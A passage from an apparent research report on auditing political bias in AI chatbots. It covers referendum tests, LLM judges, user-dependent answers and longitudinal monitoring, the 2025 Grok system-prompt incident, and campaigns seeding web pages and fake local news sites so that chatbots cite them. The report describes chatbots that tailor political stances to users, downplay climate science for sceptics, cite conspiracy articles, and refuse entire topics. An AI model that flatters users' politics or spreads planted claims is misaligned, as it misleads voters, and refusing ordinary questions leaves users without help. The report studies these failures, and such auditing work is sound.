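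In the headline result, 90 percent of election answers failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and sources. The separate figures for each criterion are more informative, because the combined rate can be much higher than any single one. For example, if 36 percent of answers contained an error, 60 percent failed on each of the other two criteria, and the failures were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.64 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 90 percent.

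In 35 percent of answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. ChatGPT did so in 51 percent of its answers and Grok in 44 percent. Citing these outlets can be appropriate, since Global Times is a reasonable source for what the Chinese government wants people to believe. It is a serious problem if the assistant presents their claims as independent reporting.

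### Why the results conflict

The clearest demonstration that the design affects the result comes from Switzerland. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models two tests based on the same country's politics. One was Smartvote, a voting advice questionnaire that 184 sitting members of parliament from the six main parties had also completed. Its answers run from "no" (0) through "rather no" (25) and "rather yes" (75) to "yes" (100), and Barmettler measured how well a model matched a party with this formula:

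agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

If the model answers "yes" and a politician "rather yes", the difference is 25 and their agreement is about 94. If the politician answers "no", their agreement is 0. The 66 models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

The other test used 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, read the government's short summary of each proposal and voted yes or no. Barmettler counted how often their votes matched each party's official recommendation. On Smartvote, these models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referenda they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Agreement shifted away from the left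 in all eight models.

Barmettler explains the shift mainly by the costs that come with a specific bill. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that becomes more cautious will agree with them less often, even if it doesn't favor the right. Grok's votes fit this explanation well, because it rejected 45 of the 48 proposals, including 91 percent of the progressive ones and 94 percent of the conservative ones. Mistral's model behaved similarly. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so general caution doesn't obviously explain their shift.

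The models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referenda. Contrary to Barmettler's argument, memory could explain the shift toward the centre, because a model that repeats past results will agree most with the parties that usually win, and in Switzerland those tend to be in the centre. Barmettler could check two of the models on eight referenda held after their release. They matched these results slightly less often than earlier ones, but eight votes are too few to tell whether the drop is real. The experiment shows that a leftward score on a questionnaire doesn't reliably predict how a model will vote on a bill, but it is weaker evidence that the models are moderates.

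An auditor who tests only how well a model recognises slant also learns little about the news summaries it would write. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right, then told them to summarise 1,000 others either faithfully or from a particular position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at labelling. Grok 4 was only average at labelling but was by far the best at writing slanted summaries on request: 95 percent of its left-leaning summaries and 83 percent of its right-leaning ones came across as intended, compared with 85 and 61 percent for Claude. Most models labelled too many articles as centrist, whereas Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often called neutral articles left-leaning.

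The same model can even come first in one test and last in another. The company Vetto had a simulated user argue with each model for 26 to 30 messages and press it to take sides. It then checked the conversation against up to 11 standards, such as keeping a stable position and not endorsing the user's view. Four of its models had also been in the Post's test:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post) | Standards met under pressure (Vetto) |
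|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |

Gemini mentioned both sides when asked once but usually gave in to a persistent user. Neither result is wrong, but the single-question test is more relevant to someone who wants a quick explanation, and the test with a persistent user is more relevant to someone who wants to argue at length. Answers also vary with the user's identity and the model version.

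Whether an answer counts as slanted also depends on the country. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 endorsed single-payer health care, a left-leaning position in the United States but one that would hardly distinguish a Swedish party from the others. The same answers could put a model on the left in the United States and in the middle in Sweden.

### Models as judges

A set of 148,000 texts is too large to read by hand, so most large audits use a language model to score the answers. How well this works depends on the task. The Post had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, repeat the reporter's check of whether each answer contained an argument for each side, which is a fairly easy task, and the two agreed in 98 percent of cases. Vetto used four models from different companies as judges on subtler questions, such as whether the assistant had adopted the user's loaded language, and they were unanimous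 in only 55 to 66 percent of verdicts. All four still ranked the models being tested in the same order, so a panel can be useful for comparing models even when individual verdicts are doubtful.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade responses to its paired prompts, including Claude's own responses. GPT-5 also graded some of them, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. These figures overstate how reliable the graders are, because most pairs passed and graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on about 82 percent of them (0.9² + 0.1²).

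According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude grader failed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue is complex. GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs. The gap between the two graders was largest for Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model graded it.

Agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share. If two models learned from similar text that one side's vocabulary is neutral, they will agree and both be wrong. Kennedy and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to judge all their summaries, yet none of the nine models they tested, Gemini included, matched the reference labels on more than 48 percent of real articles, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The reference labels are debatable too, but a single judge of such uncertain accuracy is a weak basis for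 claiming small differences between models. Timoneda's approach is better because it uses two judges from different developers and checks both against human coders. Those coders should come from more than one side of politics.

### What neutrality could mean

Even a perfect judge needs a definition of neutrality. If neutrality means equal treatment, an assistant asked whether the death penalty should exist should present the best case for each side with the same care. This works well for disputes about values, and Hall told the Post that people preferred such answers even to ones that matched their own party. But when one side's case rests on a false claim, giving both sides equal space makes the claim look stronger than it is.

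A standard of accuracy avoids that problem. An assistant should report what the research on deterrence has found, whichever side benefits, and an audit should not penalise it if correct answers help one party more often than the other. But evidence about deterrence can't settle whether the state should be allowed to execute murderers. Hall argues that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts, and a standard of accuracy can't determine whose values to add.

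An auditor could instead use the midpoint of public opinion. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so an assistant that argued only against it, as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model did, would be further from the midpoint than one that argued only for it. An assistant held to this standard would need a different answer in a country where most people oppose executions, and a new one whenever opinion changed. Many scholars also object that a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit whoever is already stronger.

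OpenAI's test counts an unjustified refusal to answer as a form of bias, and Anthropic's test reports refusals as a failure to help. For voting advice, however, many people would consider a refusal the best answer. Refusal rates can also vary with the language and length of the material a model is given. In Barmettler's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the referendum questions when given a short summary in German, 54 percent when the summary was in Romansh, and 13 percent when given the full German booklet.

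These standards conflict, so an auditor has to choose one before calculating any score. Averaging several standards still requires someone to decide how much each one counts. President Trump's executive order requires AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but Hall writes in *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration has not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, which in practice leaves the decision to technology executives. Anthropic and the Post have published the code for their tests, so anyone who prefers a different standard can change the scoring and rerun them.

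## Audits that vary the user and repeat over time

An assistant that averages 5 on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal) may be giving everybody a balanced answer. It may also be giving liberals a 9 and conservatives a 1, or refusing to take a position, which auditors often score as 5. Single-question bias tests can't distinguish these cases, because the auditor asks every question as the same anonymous user. The tests also cover only the version running that day, which the provider may replace a month later. To catch influence that depends on the user or the date, auditors have to vary the user and repeat the test.

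### A policy for each user and topic

Timoneda calls the pattern of an assistant's political answers its speech regime, and writes it as

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

Here u is the user's political identity, as far as the assistant can infer it from the conversation, t is the topic, and the vertical bar means "given". The other letters describe the assistant's response. Engagement (e) is whether it takes a position, and stance (s) is which position it takes. Transmission (τ) is what it conveys without taking a position, for example through the wording of a refusal or its answer to a later related question. If the policy doesn't depend on u, the assistant is like a newspaper that prints the same text for all its readers.

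An average hides this policy because it mixes engagement with stance. If an auditor scores refusals as 5, the average for one kind of user is

average = share answered × average stance + share refused × 5

Suppose an assistant takes a position in only a fifth of its answers, and those answers score 1 for conservative users and 9 for liberal users. The rest score a neutral 5. The averages for the two groups are then 4.2 and 5.8, and if the groups are the same size, the overall average is 5. That average makes the assistant look neutral, even though it takes opposite positions with the two groups.

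Timoneda describes five types of regime. An engager answers most users and adapts its position to them. A fixed-position system also answers most users but gives them all the same position. An abstainer answers almost no users. A conditional engager also answers few users, but adapts its position when it does. A selective abstainer answers some kinds of user much more often than others.

### Six systems and 7,500 conversations

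In the summer of 2026, Timoneda ran a preregistered experiment on six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's open model Gemma 4. The 7,500 conversations covered abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a trivial control, pineapple on pizza.

Each conversation followed a script. The user made small talk and then revealed a randomly assigned view over several messages. The abortion conversations used five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and a sixth group of users who revealed nothing. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. These three messages were the same for everyone, so any systematic difference between the answers comes from what the user had said earlier.

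An answer counted as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length. Earlier studies that varied the user had recorded only explicit refusals, which are rare. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, although both were also among the systems tested. They agreed on the classification in 94 percent of cases, and the main results hold with either judge alone. The human check was more limited, because the judges had given a stance score to only 145 of the 700 answers that Timoneda scored by hand. For those 145, the correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores was 0.74.

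The table shows the abortion results for users at the two extremes, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The averages leave out refusals.

| System | Strongly conservative users: share answered | Average stance | Strongly liberal users: share answered | Average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 4.82 | 90% | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 0.09 | 26% | 8.21 |
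| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9% | 6.65 | 31% | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 0.07 | 24% | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | moderate | 5% | moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | | 0% | |

GPT's answers to strongly liberal users supported legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strongly conservative users proposed a compromise. Gemma refused all 900 times.

Claude, the selective abstainer, took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. If refusals count as 5, its average hardly changes with the user, so an ordinary bias score would miss this difference. Some of these conservatives got a liberal answer and some a conservative one, so Claude was not simply agreeing with them. The script may partly explain the difference. The strongly conservative user wants a ban with "no exceptions", and Claude's reply to that statement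 always argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Having already objected, Claude may have been more likely to take a position when asked for one. But the strongly liberal user's demand that abortion be "legal, full stop" is also absolute, and it had no such effect.

Grok and DeepSeek are both conditional engagers, but their answers differed greatly. DeepSeek gave each side the answer it wanted. On average, Grok's answers to strongly conservative users supported a near-total ban, while its answers to strongly liberal users were slightly on the restrictive side of the middle. These averages come from few answers, about 20 for Grok's strongly conservative users.

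DeepSeek's polite refusals also came after it had agreed with the user. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the replies to the user's opening statements, before the user had asked anything about the law. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones.

A system's type can change with the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused nearly everyone, while DeepSeek answered most users, with scores ranging from 1.74 for strong supporters of Spanish unity to 9.81 for strong supporters of independence. Timoneda's labels therefore describe a system's behavior on one topic, and calling Claude a selective abstainer in general would be a mistake.

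### How much of this is sycophancy

The pizza control shows that all six systems tend toward sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, when nothing is at stake. Each was more favourable to pineapple when the user liked it, and Grok's answers differed by almost 9 points between users who hated it and users who loved it.

Timoneda concludes that the systems can adapt to a user's politics and that their restraint on politics is a policy. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the experiment can't show whether developers chose the restraint or it emerged from training on balanced answers to political questions.

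Sycophancy explains DeepSeek's answers on abortion well, but not Grok's, which treated the two sides differently. In its replies to the opening statements, Grok told strongly liberal users that abortion should be restricted, whereas a purely sycophantic system would have agreed with them. An audit would have found Grok sycophantic if it had tested only conservative users and contrarian if it had tested only liberal ones.

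Most systems did not adapt their answers to the user when the question was settled. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, four systems gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Gemma stated the scientific consensus to most users but refused to take a position in about half of its answers to sceptics, which presented a settled question to them as an open one.

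Grok answered climate sceptics but often played down the severity of warming, and it took their side outright in roughly a quarter of its answers. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.78, while its first answers to users who had revealed nothing about themselves averaged 9.64. Accommodation doesn't explain the whole gap, because answers to users who strongly accepted the science also scored lower, at 8.35. In a later test on vaccine safety, Grok's answers to moderate sceptics averaged 3.71.

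Accommodation can also spread to subjects the user has not mentioned. At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. When Grok took a position, it answered with a plain "yes" 35 percent of the time for strongly anti-abortion users and never for users who favoured abortion rights. The 35 percent amounts to 16 answers, and the user had just asked Grok to guess their politics, which probably made the spillover more likely. The result also depends on which model judged the answers. GPT-5.5 scored a plain "yes" as 0 and Claude scored it as 5, and with Claude's scores alone the spillover is no longer statistically significant.

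### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda had run the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, which allows a comparison with Grok 4.3. A single judge, GPT-5.5, scored both sets, so the figures for Grok 4.3 differ slightly from those above.

| User | Grok 3: share answered | Average stance | Grok 4.3: share answered | Average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
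| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

With refusals scored as 5, the overall average fell only slightly, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3, but the answers given to strongly liberal users changed much more. When they answered these users, Grok 3 strongly supported abortion rights and Grok 4.3 took a slightly restrictive position. Grok 4.3 also answered conservatives much more often.

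The newer version gave more conservative answers to strong liberals but less restrictive answers to moderate conservatives, so Timoneda's description of it as significantly more conservative does not hold for every group of users. The comparison is also weaker than the main experiment because it covers 250 conversations per release, the February data were not preregistered, and Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice. The change for strong liberals is the most solid result, with 34 answers from the older release and 44 from the newer one.

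Nobody can repeat the February test, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3. The comparison exists only because Timoneda had kept the conversations.

### The MIT study of the 2024 election

Metaxa and Engler argue that occasional audits are not enough, because researchers can't go back and put new questions to an assistant as it was last month. They say somebody should put the same questions to the main models every day or week and keep the answers. They give four reasons, abbreviated as DEEP. Models are dynamic, since their answers change even between announced updates. The answers are ephemeral, since many disappear when the user closes the page. The models are also embedded in larger products with their own filters, and they are increasingly personalised.

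The largest attempt so far is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They collected over 16 million answers, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025). They spent about $33,500 and used another $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

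The team started with 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". The answers to some questions, such as those about recent stories or the likely winner, should have changed as the campaign developed. The answers to others should have stayed the same, such as how the election process works or what the debate about healthcare was before 2024. The team also included 32 questions on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If a model's answers to everything shift on the same day, the provider has probably updated the whole model. If only the election answers shift, the change is more likely to be specific to politics, such as a new safeguard.

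To compare millions of free-text answers, Cen and colleagues used software that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated how far each day's answer (a) was from the model's average answer to the same question (b):

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. A sudden, lasting jump suggests that something has changed. However, the method registers any change of wording and does not measure its political direction. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used slightly different words before and after a jump but declined to predict the vote both times.

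The researchers found three such jumps. The one on 2 October affected only GPT-4o and matched an update by OpenAI. They could not explain the other two, on 3 and 24 September. The 3 September jump appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, and Cen and colleagues take it as a sign that the models had changed. But two competing companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, and the researchers were using a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also switched to a different Perplexity model that day. An accidental change in their own software seems at least as likely as a change in the models. Auditors could check for this by running an open model on their own computer alongside the others. Its weights can't change, so if its answers jump too, the audit itself caused the jump.

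Many models refused to say who would win, so Cen and colleagues inferred a prediction by asking each model how different groups of voters would answer exit-poll questions. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of Harris voters, 20 percent of Trump voters and 36 percent of all voters will call the economy good. If h is Harris's share of the vote, then 60h + 20(1 − h) = 36, so h is 40 percent, which implies a Trump win. In the real data, the same model's answers often implied a Harris win on one question and a Trump win on another, so there was no consistent forecast behind the refusals.

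Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Kulp that such studies should become a regular part of every American election. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) draws on one such project, the LLM Election Observatory, which has been recording AI systems' answers about the 2026 midterms and the articles they cite. Several of its questions closely resemble those from 2024, so it may be possible to compare the two elections.

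### Telling a real change from chance

An auditor who asks a question once in June and once in July learns almost nothing from a difference between the answers, because models choose their words partly at random. Cen and colleagues reduced this randomness as far as the providers' settings allowed, but the answers still varied from day to day. For instance, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave different accounts of recent news about Joe Biden on different days, even though it had no internet access.

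The remedy is to ask many times in each period. Suppose 50 percent of an assistant's answers are one-sided in June, and an auditor wants to be able to notice a rise to 55 percent in July. With the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 percent power), the number of answers needed in each month is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

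where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. This gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers per month. With only 50 answers per month, the share would have to rise to about 76 percent before the auditor had the same chance of noticing.

The formula assumes independent answers. If an auditor takes three answers from each conversation and the three always match, 1,560 answers count as only 520 independent ones. Timoneda's answers also came in threes, and the analysis included a check that accounted for this.

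Asking exactly the same questions in both periods prevents a change in the questions from looking like a change in the assistant. It can also reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose the assistant is one-sided 10 percent of the time on half of the questions and 90 percent of the time on the other half, and both figures rise by 5 points. The average still rises from 50 to 55 percent, but the answers to each question are more predictable, so about 560 answers per month are enough. However, the result applies only to those questions, and a provider that knows them could adjust the assistant's answers to them.

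Auditors also need to know which model they tested. A provider may redirect a model name to a new version, so Hagar's software records both the name it requests and the name the provider reports. It can also run the test conditions in random order, so an update partway through affects them all about equally.

Monitoring many topics raises the problem of multiple tests again. Metaxa and Engler's own system, AI Watchman, asks about hundreds of topics every week. If an auditor tests 300 topics for a change each week at the 5 percent threshold, about 15 will appear to have changed even if nothing has. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. In the example above, this raises the number of answers needed from 1,560 to about 4,200 per topic, or nearly 1.3 million a week for all 300. The MIT study collected about a million a week from all its models together. An approach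 that needs fewer answers is to collect a fresh, larger sample on a topic as soon as its results appear to jump.

In AI Watchman's early findings, GPT-5 apparently refused more questions about abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and returned to normal a week later. The month before, GPT-4.1 may have refused more questions about Israel during the attacks on Gaza. Metaxa and Engler say that the data can't prove that these events caused the changes, which may reflect companies' internal decisions. With hundreds of topics, a one-week spike on one of them will also sometimes occur by chance, and some event in the news will usually seem to explain it.

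### AI agents as test users

Scripted users like Timoneda's say the same thing whatever the system replies. An AI agent (a language model that can take actions) can respond to what it sees, so it can behave more like a person. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used agents to audit the social network X, whose personalised feed is hard to audit for the same reason as a personalised assistant.

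One audit of X used 1,120 accounts for just over three weeks from Election Day 2024. GPT-4o controlled the accounts according to 14 invented personas, based on census data and a Pew classification of American voters. For each post, it decided whether the persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty were a baseline, and the other 60 each differed from it in one detail that X could see or infer: age, gender or location. GPT-4o received the same persona description for all 80, so any difference in what the accounts saw should have come from how X treated that detail.

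On average, these details made almost no difference. The researchers tested 18 average effects, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, when about 13 would be expected by chance. The researchers also found real differences between personas in a joint test for every kind of content they measured. Changing the gender or location on the profile increased left-leaning content for some personas and reduced it for others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Morosini and colleagues call the results for individual personas exploratory because each comparison involved only 20 accounts per side.

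The agents also compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. The share of right-leaning posts was 23 percent higher in the algorithmic feed, while the share of left-leaning posts was not clearly different. For left-leaning personas, the share of toxic posts was 80 percent higher in the algorithmic feed, while for right-leaning personas it was about the same in both feeds.

Auditors could test an assistant in a similar way, by having agents chat with it for weeks as different people, let it build up a memory of them, and then all ask the same question about a ballot measure. In the X audit, though, GPT-4o's portrayal of a 60-year-old conservative may be a stereotype, and X may treat new accounts differently from ten-year-old ones. These problems matter less for the comparison between accounts with the same persona, since GPT-4o's quirks affect them all. They matter more for the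 overall estimates of what X promotes, because the feed responds to what the agents like and follow.

### Auditing agents that search and remember

Assistants increasingly work as agents that search the web, open pages and consult stored notes about the user before they answer. Hagar built a framework called TRACE to test these parts separately. A researcher runs a model inside open-source software and can change its instructions, tools or memory while keeping everything else the same. TRACE records everything the model receives and does, so the researcher doesn't have to guess at its steps from the final answer.

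In October 2026, Hagar tested whether a note about the user changes which sources a model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the midterms, such as whether fraud was likely to decide them. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. In some trials the model had no memory of the user, and in others it had a short note such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar ran each combination of model, question and memory ten times, for 3,000 trials in total. He paired each answer given with a note with one the same model gave without a note, when the articles were in the same order.

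A note that the user liked a particular publisher had the largest effect. It raised the chance that this publisher was among the first three sources cited by 33 to 39 percentage points. The Republican note shifted the first three sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The Democratic note had no clear effect, possibly because the models already cited more left-leaning sources without a note. As expected, a note that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect.

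Hagar made seven main comparisons and corrected for them with Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than dividing the threshold by seven every time. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 7, the next smallest below 0.05 / 6, and so on until one fails.

The most worrying result came from a note saying that the user didn't trust the mainstream media. It raised the share of answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article by an average of 6 percentage points, but results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article in 54 percent of answers with the note and 24 percent without it, while OpenAI's models never cited it. A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, because an answer may cite an article to correct it. The note also said that the user was "developing a theory" about the integrity of the election, and a model might reasonably show such a person articles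 that support the theory. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether distrust of the media alone would have had the same effect.

### Real accounts and real memories

All these test users differ from real ones in what the system knows about them. Timoneda's users explained their politics minutes before asking the question, and Hagar's models had a single sentence of memory about the user. A real account may hold years of conversations, mostly about work, health or recipes. An old political remark could get lost among them, or the assistant might infer someone's politics from hundreds of small details, more accurately than from anything they would say outright. Hagar found no significant effect from notes that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, occupations that lean strongly Democratic and Republican respectively, which is some evidence that weak hints have little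 effect.

The systems differed from real products too. The studies by Timoneda and by Cen and colleagues mostly used programming interfaces, which lack the consumer apps' memory of the user. Cen and colleagues decided against testing the apps because the apps limited how many questions a user could ask and might have remembered one day's questions when answering the next day's. Avoiding that would have required opening new accounts every day, which would have had no history to personalise from.

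Auditors could recruit a few thousand people to ask their own assistants the same political question, once with memory on and once with it off. Repeating each version several times would separate the effect of memory from random variation. Participants would have to share the answers, which might reveal private details, and the people willing to do so might not be typical. The audit would also miss any effect of how people phrase their own questions, because everyone would use the auditor's wording.

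## Finding the cause of a slant and getting access to check it

An audit can show that an assistant favours one party without showing why. The slant may come from the language model, the system prompt, a filter or the pages the assistant retrieves, and each would need a different fix. Auditors narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time and asking the same questions again.

In an invented example, an auditor asks an assistant about housing policy in four set-ups and counts how many answers give only Party A's arguments:

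| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 40% |
| Model with system prompt | 35% | 60% |

Search adds 10 points to the model alone but 25 points when the system prompt is in place. The extra 15 points come from combining the two. Perhaps the prompt contains an instruction to stick closely to the pages the model finds, and those pages favour Party A. An auditor who tested search only without the system prompt would underestimate the effect of search.

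### What outsiders can compare

The provider can run all four set-ups, but outsiders can usually only question the finished product through its website and the model through its programming interface (API). In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within seconds of each other and with memory turned off. The questions tested knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy, but not party politics.

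Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than answers on the website, and slightly more consistent when the researchers repeated a question. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy. In it, a model judges someone's account of a personal conflict, then a version that swaps who was right and who was wrong. The model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 28 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. If political sycophancy behaves similarly, audits that use only the API could seriously underestimate it.

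A gap like this suggests that something between the model and the user affects the answers, but the cause remains unknown. The gap may even come from a difference in the model itself, because providers don't reveal exactly which version their websites use.

Auditors can also add a provider's system prompt to their API requests and check whether the gap closes. Wang and colleagues did this for five of the systems, using prompts that were circulating publicly. The answers became about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, barely changed (from 6.5 to 6.4 points). The real prompts could still explain the gap, since the public copies may have been old or incomplete.

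Where the product allows it, switching search off is a simple way to test whether search causes a slant. Gemini didn't allow it, so Wang and colleagues had to ask it not to search, which is less reliable. If the slant disappears without search, the retrieved pages are the most likely cause, but the model may also be answering more cautiously because it lacks recent facts. Even when search matters, the bias may lie in which pages the assistant retrieves or in how it describes them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) calls these source-level and language-level bias. To separate them, a researcher has to control the search tool and give the model the same pages under different instructions.

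Comparing releases shows when a slant appeared but rarely why, because a developer may change the training data, post-training and system prompt at once. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that developers also make many updates without announcing them. Changes on the web can affect answers too. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that chatbots' answers to a false claim can improve after reporters debunk it, because the chatbots start citing the new articles.

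### The Grok incident of May 2025

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. According to Neowin, xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, to the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online. The person who made it bypassed xAI's review process. xAI did not name the person or disclose the exact wording of the change.

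xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without a review, and to have a team watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The published prompts told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that few other major AI companies had made theirs public, Anthropic being one.

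xAI's explanation is plausible, because the behaviour started suddenly and concerned a single topic, and a bias from the training data would be unlikely to appear overnight. But only xAI could see the history of the prompt, so outsiders had to take its word for what had happened. Grok had also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was to blame.

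Publishing the prompts lets auditors run the model with them and compare its answers with those of the live bot. If the live bot is more slanted, the published prompts may be incomplete, or another layer may be responsible. If the answers match, the published prompts could still differ from the real ones, since different prompts can produce similar answers. An audit through the API alone would probably have missed the May incident, because the change affected the bot on X.

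Grok's users noticed the change quickly, and a few screenshots were enough to show it, because the chatbot brought up South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects such as baseball. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, each answer would have looked fairly normal. If it had made one-sided answers only slightly more common, even an auditor would have needed large samples from before and after the change to detect it. Omissions are also hard to spot. Engadget notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February too, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

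### Changing answers by changing the web

People outside an AI company can edit the web pages its assistant reads, even though they can't edit its system prompt. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature. Chatbots had little information about him, and he added a question-and-answer page to his website on the advice of CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something. Afterwards, a chatbot that had recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses, favoured him instead.

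This may have been chance, since there was only one answer before and one after. Jordan Haines, Run for Something's chief technology officer, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers, but he leads the team that built CampSight. In a test by CaucusAI, which also works in this business, new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes, The New York Times reports.

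Some plans go beyond a candidate's own website. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, describes a consulting firm's pitch to the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and posts on Reddit. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected his platform. This was only a proposal, and the campaign did not respond to Reuters.

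In October 2026, NPR found ten websites that posed as local news, each promoting a Democrat in a competitive House race. Updating a campaign website is ordinary campaigning, and readers can see whose site it is, but these sites hid their purpose, and NPR couldn't find out who ran them. ChatGPT cited at least one of them in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, for example, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that looks like a local newspaper but had only 16 stories, all about McCann.

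*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. ChatGPT's answers must therefore depend on how it finds and selects sources, as well as on the sites' existence.

Source bias can also arise without any fake sites. The New York Times reports that Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right websites and those with very low factual standards were easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones. An assistant could then cite more of the unreliable sites even if nobody at the AI company intended it.

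### What citation logs reveal

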